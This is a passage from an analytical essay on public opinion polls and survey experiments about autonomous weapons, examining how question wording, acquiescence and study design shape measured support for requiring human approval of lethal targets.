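Carpenter and Horowitz had argued partly about whether opposition to killer robots was moral or practical. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, separate two questions that this contrast combines. The first is whether a person holds a view as a moral conviction. The second is whether the view is about the weapon's inherent nature or the consequences of using it. For example, a person can be morally certain that armies must protect civilians and for that reason support whichever weapon kills fewer of them.

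Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of reasoning, which Horowitz and Maxey, in a 2020 draft, called moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology scepticism. Roughly, people reasoning from moral instinct object to a machine killing at all, while those concerned with moral outcomes care about who gets hurt. People concerned with operational outcomes care about whether the weapon works, and technology sceptics distrust the machine without a strong moral conviction about it.

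They tested the framework in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on whether civilians would be protected. The results support both Carpenter's claim that morality matters a great deal to people's answers and Horowitz's claim that many of those answers can change. The Nigerian drone experiment fits these findings, because the information that changed so many people's views there was about civilians.

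Someone who objects to machines killing people will probably want a human to approve every human target, however accurate the software becomes. Someone whose moral concern is civilian deaths might accept a human authorising only a class of targets if that reduced those deaths. Both would tell Ipsos that they oppose killer robots, and both might give morality as the reason.

### If other countries build them first

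In 2025, the pollster Gallup and the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project asked Americans about AI-enabled autonomous weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39% supported developing them for conflicts with other countries and 48% opposed it. When asked to suppose that other nations developed the weapons first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May, and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. Axios' headline names China, but Gallup's account of the question mentions only other nations.

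The sample is too large for a 14-point rise to be sampling error. But Gallup seems to have put both questions to the same people. Anyone who has just opposed the weapons and is then asked "but what if other countries had them first?" can see what has changed, and may take it as an invitation to reconsider. Others may repeat their first answer to look consistent. These effects would bias the measured rise in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the results how large either one was.

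If Gallup had randomly assigned half the sample to answer only the plain question and the other half only the one about rivals, no one would have had an earlier answer to revise or defend. Horowitz had already found in an experiment that news of rivals' programmes raises support, which makes the direction of Gallup's result believable, but its size, 14 points, is less certain.

### Who approves the target

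Horowitz varied the purpose and effectiveness of the weapons and whether others were developing them. Rosendorf and colleagues varied the enemy, the risk of mistakes and the accountability of officers. Gallup varied only what other nations were doing. None of them varied who approves the target.

The Nigerian experiment comes close to testing support for human approval of individual targets, though not by design, because respondents had to choose between a pilot who picks the target and a program that picks it. The commander had already decided on the camp and the enemy, so the autonomous drone worked under something like target-class authorisation. A majority of 61% accepted this when it meant fewer mistakes. But the researchers didn't offer a compromise in which the drone finds the target and waits for a human to approve it. Some of the 61% might well have preferred that, particularly if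 it was just as accurate.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative American sample that varied the division of labour between human and machine. Moving from full human to full machine control had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. As the machine's autonomy increased, people blamed the drone's operator less when a mistake killed civilians. The finding on reliability does not fit well with the survey in which people guessed error rates of 55% and 37%, but that survey asked people to rate two drones side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. The experiments also compared broader differences in autonomy than the difference between approving a target and approving a class of targets. An experiment on individual approval would have to change that step while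 keeping the weapon's other functions the same.

The Australian study *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) put the choice to people more directly, though without random assignment. It gave 1,980 people a limited budget to improve two military machines. One was a submarine that blew up mines without human permission when its confidence that it had found one reached 99%. Only 7% paid for a version that always needed permission, while 61% chose one that needed it when confidence was below 99% and 31% left the submarine fully autonomous. For a bomb-dropping drone, 28% bought human-assisted decision-making and 40% bought video recordings of the strikes.

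Asked directly, 54% of these Australians supported developing technology that can detect and strike a target autonomously. Another 25% opposed it unless it was better than humans, and 8% opposed it even then. These figures suggest that insisting on approval for every target is a minority view, but the design makes that minority look smaller than it is. Respondents had to divide the same money among human control, batteries and sensors, so those who left out human control may still have wanted it. A submarine's mistake about a mine is also much less troubling than a drone's mistake about a person.

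## Polls that ask about human approval

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to grant the military broader access to its AI models or lose a $200 million contract. The company refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. By early March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had sued, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Several pollsters then asked Americans about the dispute, and some asked directly whether a human should have to approve the use of force.

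### The poll for ITIF

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. It also reports that 75% agreed that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar reason for refusing the Pentagon, according to DW (2026).

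Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy "AI-controlled weapons". The largest group, 49%, wanted it to research them but not deploy them, and 13% opposed even research.

Among Republicans, 81% wanted a human to make the final decision and 35% wanted to deploy AI-controlled weapons. Those shares add up to 116%, so at least 16% of Republicans must have wanted both. Some of them may simply have agreed with two attractive statements. They may also have had in mind a weapon that AI steers and a human authorises, which would make the two answers consistent.

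Morning Consult also found that 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, which suggests that few of them had thought about what a "final decision" involves. The 79% still has some value, because people can have views about killing by machine without following a contract dispute. More than half (54%) were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets by themselves, but about as many were very concerned about each of the other AI dangers listed, from misinformation to online tracking.

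Support for human control went beyond support for Anthropic. Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters in March and found that 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. But in the ITIF poll, 81% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision.

### The poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation

Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults in another online poll from 6 to 8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. The group's president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the full wording and the weighted number of people who chose each answer. The percentages below come from those counts.

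| Question, in the order asked | For human control | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should lethal decisions involve "meaningful human judgment"? | 75.5% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Should AI weapons ever be allowed to decide alone to take a life? | 56.8% | 28.7% | 14.5% |
| Should a human operator have to approve lethal force before an AI system takes a life? | 72.2% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| Should US military policy require that approval before an AI system kills a target? | 73.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
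| Should the military have safeguards against AI mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons? | 66.1% | 17.7% | 16.1% |

The question about safeguards combined two subjects, so someone who worried about surveillance but not weapons could not answer it accurately. Morning Consult also asked what the government should do if an AI company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Of the respondents, 41% would negotiate limits, 16% would ban the company from doing business in the country, 12% would force it to comply and 31% were unsure. The other four questions were about surveillance alone.

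Only one of the poll's five questions was worded so that agreeing meant opposing human control. It asked whether AI weapons may decide alone, and support for human control drops by more than 15 points on it. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), which announced the poll, led with the 75% who wanted meaningful human judgment and left out this weaker result.

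### People who agreed with both

Of the people polled, 1,589 supported requiring an operator's approval, but only 1,250 rejected letting AI weapons decide alone. At least 339 people, or 15% of the sample, therefore supported requiring approval without rejecting weapons that decide alone.

Not all 339 necessarily endorsed both. On the question about AI deciding alone, 319 people were unsure, and if all of them supported the approval rule, as few as about 20 people could have said yes to both. That is unlikely, because between 306 and 326 people were unsure on each of the first three questions, which suggests that they were mostly the same people. If so, few of them supported the rule, and most of the 339 said yes to both.

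About 632 people agreed that AI weapons should be allowed to decide alone, but only 285 opposed requiring an operator's approval. More than half of those who favoured letting the weapons decide alone therefore did not oppose a rule that would prevent this.

Acquiescence would produce this pattern, since people who tend to agree with survey statements would agree with both. A mistake in the questionnaire probably contributed. Morning Consult asked "Do you believe AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own", which calls for a yes or a no, but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The question ended with "without a human making the final decision". A hurried respondent who wanted a human to decide could have ticked "strongly agree" to say so, particularly after doing the same on the previous question.

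Someone could also agree with both statements without contradiction. The word "ever" covers even rare exceptions, so a person might want approval as a general rule but allow an exception for a ship under missile attack. That person would more naturally choose "somewhat agree", though. Yet 324 people strongly agreed that AI weapons should be allowed to decide alone, more than twice the 143 who strongly opposed the approval rule. Confusion or automatic agreement probably explains much of the overlap.

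Both errors would make the 57% too low an estimate of how many people reject machines deciding alone. Acquiescence would also make the 72% too high an estimate of support for the rule. True support for some kind of human approval is probably between the two figures, which is still a majority.

### Six uses of AI in nine countries

To measure support for military AI, Jungherr and colleagues asked respondents to rate six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), rather than agree or disagree with statements. The survey ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026. Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and each set of three went from less to more automated. The averages below weight the nine countries equally.

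| Use of AI | Label in the study | Nine countries | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Non-lethal decision support | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
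| Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | Lethal decision support | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

Support falls as automation rises. The largest drop, 0.4 points, comes at the last step in automation for lethal uses. The equivalent step for non-lethal uses lowers support by less than 0.1 points.

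The paper gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but the correct midpoint is 4. The average rating for the fully autonomous system was still above 4, and so favourable, in eight countries, from 4.15 in Germany to 5.06 in Taiwan. Only Britain's average, 3.89, was below 4, and its margin of error of about 0.14 means British opinion may have been evenly balanced.

These averages probably make the public look slightly more permissive than it is, because they leave out people who felt unable to judge. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to give no rating at all. In France, 28.5% said they couldn't assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China.

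Even so, the ratings are hard to reconcile with what the same people said about the principle. Americans' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7, and Britons' was 6.13. The lowest average, in China, was still 5.49. Yet people's moral objections only weakly predicted how they rated the autonomous system. Objecting one standard deviation more strongly (a typical difference between people) went with a rating 0.17 points lower, while seeing AI as one standard deviation more beneficial went with a rating 0.74 points higher.

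People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated agreement with the principle, since all three moral statements were worded in the same direction. But the autonomous system was also an unusually mild example. Respondents read about a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", with no mention of killing people, and Jungherr and colleagues expect moral objections to be more closely tied to ratings of an offensive weapon. Some respondents may also have thought that a system that soldiers install and switch on is under human control.

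The lethal version labeled "human in the loop" also doesn't mention anyone approving a target. AI suggests attack options from live data, and a human presumably picks one, which makes this decision support. The survey therefore compares AI that advises with AI that kills alone, and has no version in which a human approves each target. The 0.4-point drop doesn't show whether support falls when the machine starts finding its own targets or only when the human stops approving them.

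### The radar drone and the wording of the polls

In the example of the drone that hunts radars inside a commander's square, the commander chose the area, the two hours and the kind of target, and the drone found the particular radar. Under most of the poll wordings, a respondent could conclude either that a human made the decision or that the machine did.

| Wording | Why the drone might pass | Why it might fail |
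|---|---|---|
| Carpenter: "human involvement in all decisions to take human life" | The commander was involved in the launch | Nobody was involved in choosing this radar |
| Ipsos: attacking targets "without human intervention" | Setting the area and time was an intervention | Nobody intervened after the launch |
| ITIF: a human makes the final decision | The launch was the last decision anybody made | The drone settled which radar to hit, and when |
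| Americans for Responsible Innovation: an operator must "approve the use of lethal force" | The commander approved force against any radar in the square | Nobody approved force against this radar |

Carpenter and Ipsos contrasted the weapons with drones that humans pilot, which probably pushed respondents towards the stricter reading. The 2026 polls for ITIF and Americans for Responsible Innovation made no such comparison. Of the tests in those polls, "meaningful human judgment" is the easiest for the radar drone to pass, because respondents had only to say that decisions should not be "left entirely" to AI, and a commander who picks the square leaves the AI only part of the decision. Two people who disagree completely about the radar drone could therefore both be among the 72% who want an operator's approval.

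Pollsters have also asked about AI choosing targets, but without mentioning who approves the attack. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March by dialling telephone numbers at random, so its result doesn't depend on volunteers from online panels. Reuters' *Most Americans Fear AI* reports that 48% of respondents to an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll said the government should never use AI to determine the target of a strike.

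Those results look much more negative than the 4.85 that Americans gave to AI "identifying potential targets". The polls used different scales and samples, but the verbs probably matter too. Software that identifies potential targets leaves somebody else to choose among them, while software that selects or determines a target may have already made that choice. Two people who agree about both cases could give Quinnipiac opposite answers if one pictured an officer with a list of probable radars and the other pictured the Harpy.

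Quinnipiac's age pattern also suggests that this question measures something different from the Ipsos surveys. Young adults opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%. In the 2020 Ipsos survey, older people were more opposed to autonomous weapons than younger people. Opinion may have shifted in five years, or young Americans may have been expressing a wider distrust of AI.

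### A treaty about the decision to fire

The poll with the clearest wording predates the Anthropic dispute. In February 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters, giving them a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for their view. The briefing, reproduced in Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes weapons programmed to find "a certain type of target" and to decide whether to fire, "independent of any human choice at the time". Respondents then considered a treaty that would let AI search for targets and aim at them but leave a person to decide whether the weapon "fires on that target". Support was 81% overall, 77% among Republicans and 85% among Democrats.

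The radar drone fairly clearly fails this test, because the commander chose before the launch, not "at the time", and no human decides whether to fire on that particular radar. The briefing even mentioned a military benefit of autonomous weapons, which is that armies could deploy thousands of them without needing as many people to control them. This makes the 81% better evidence of support for individual approval than anything in the two Morning Consult polls.

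The poll still doesn't directly compare individual approval with target-class authorisation. The treaty also included a United Nations agency with powers of inspection, which may have led some people to support or oppose it. And people who disliked fully autonomous weapons had no other treaty to support. If the pollsters had also offered a treaty that let commanders authorise a class of targets within strict limits, some of the 81% might have preferred it.

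The university has since found similar support. In a survey of 1,202 adults, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) found bipartisan majorities for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* reports that large bipartisan majorities in competitive states and districts favor banning weapons that can fire "without a direct human command". That summary phrase is looser than the 2024 wording, because an order to launch the drone could count as a direct command.

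### Distinctions the polls have not tested

A commander who approves every attack might not approve every target, because one attack can have several targets. An officer who orders a strike on a column of ten tanks has approved the attack but may not have approved each tank as a target. The operator in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation could "approve the use of lethal force" once for the whole column. Even the Maryland wording, "that target", could refer to a tank or to the column.

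The polls also don't separate attacks on people from attacks on equipment, although the ICRC would ban every autonomous weapon that targets people and allow some that target military equipment. Questions about taking "a life" seem to be about attacks on people, but they could also cover a strike on a radar that kills its crew. The Maryland briefing grouped both kinds of target together as "enemy combatant or military site". The Australian study of a mine-clearing submarine and a bomb-dropping drone suggests that people might want more control in one case than the other, but the two machines differed in too many ways for the study to isolate the reason.

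An operator could satisfy a rule requiring human approval by studying video of a suspected radar for ten minutes and checking for civilians nearby, or by accepting a software recommendation every few seconds. Jungherr and colleagues note that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice", but their survey did not vary the quality of oversight. In the March poll, "meaningful human judgment" was only about three points more popular than an operator's approval, which suggests that respondents gave the word "meaningful" little weight.

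The largest omission is the downside of requiring human approval. Waiting for a human may let a mobile radar escape or expose a pilot to its missiles, and a human may also make more mistakes than the machine. The Morning Consult questions mention none of these risks. The Maryland briefing mentioned efficiency, but it presented civilian deaths only as a danger of autonomous weapons, not as a possible result of human approval. In the Nigerian drone experiment, by contrast, most people gave up having a human pilot when the pilot was more likely to hit civilians.

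Answers to a medical question in the Quinnipiac poll suggest that combining a human with a machine might be popular. Asked to suppose that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% wanted both AI and a human to read them, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. But these respondents gave up nothing by keeping the human, and a second opinion on a scan is rarely needed within seconds.

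Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an American experiment with about 1,500 participants, half of whom consider AI weapons and half AI judges. Participants are randomly assigned to read about either fully autonomous AI or AI with human oversight. They then say how large an improvement in military success, civilian protection or cost they would need, starting at 1%, before preferring the AI system to human decision-making. Comparing the groups should show how much less improvement people demand when a human stays involved. But in the oversight version, a human "authorizes or can override each decision", which could mean either an officer who must approve every strike or one who only watches and can call it off.
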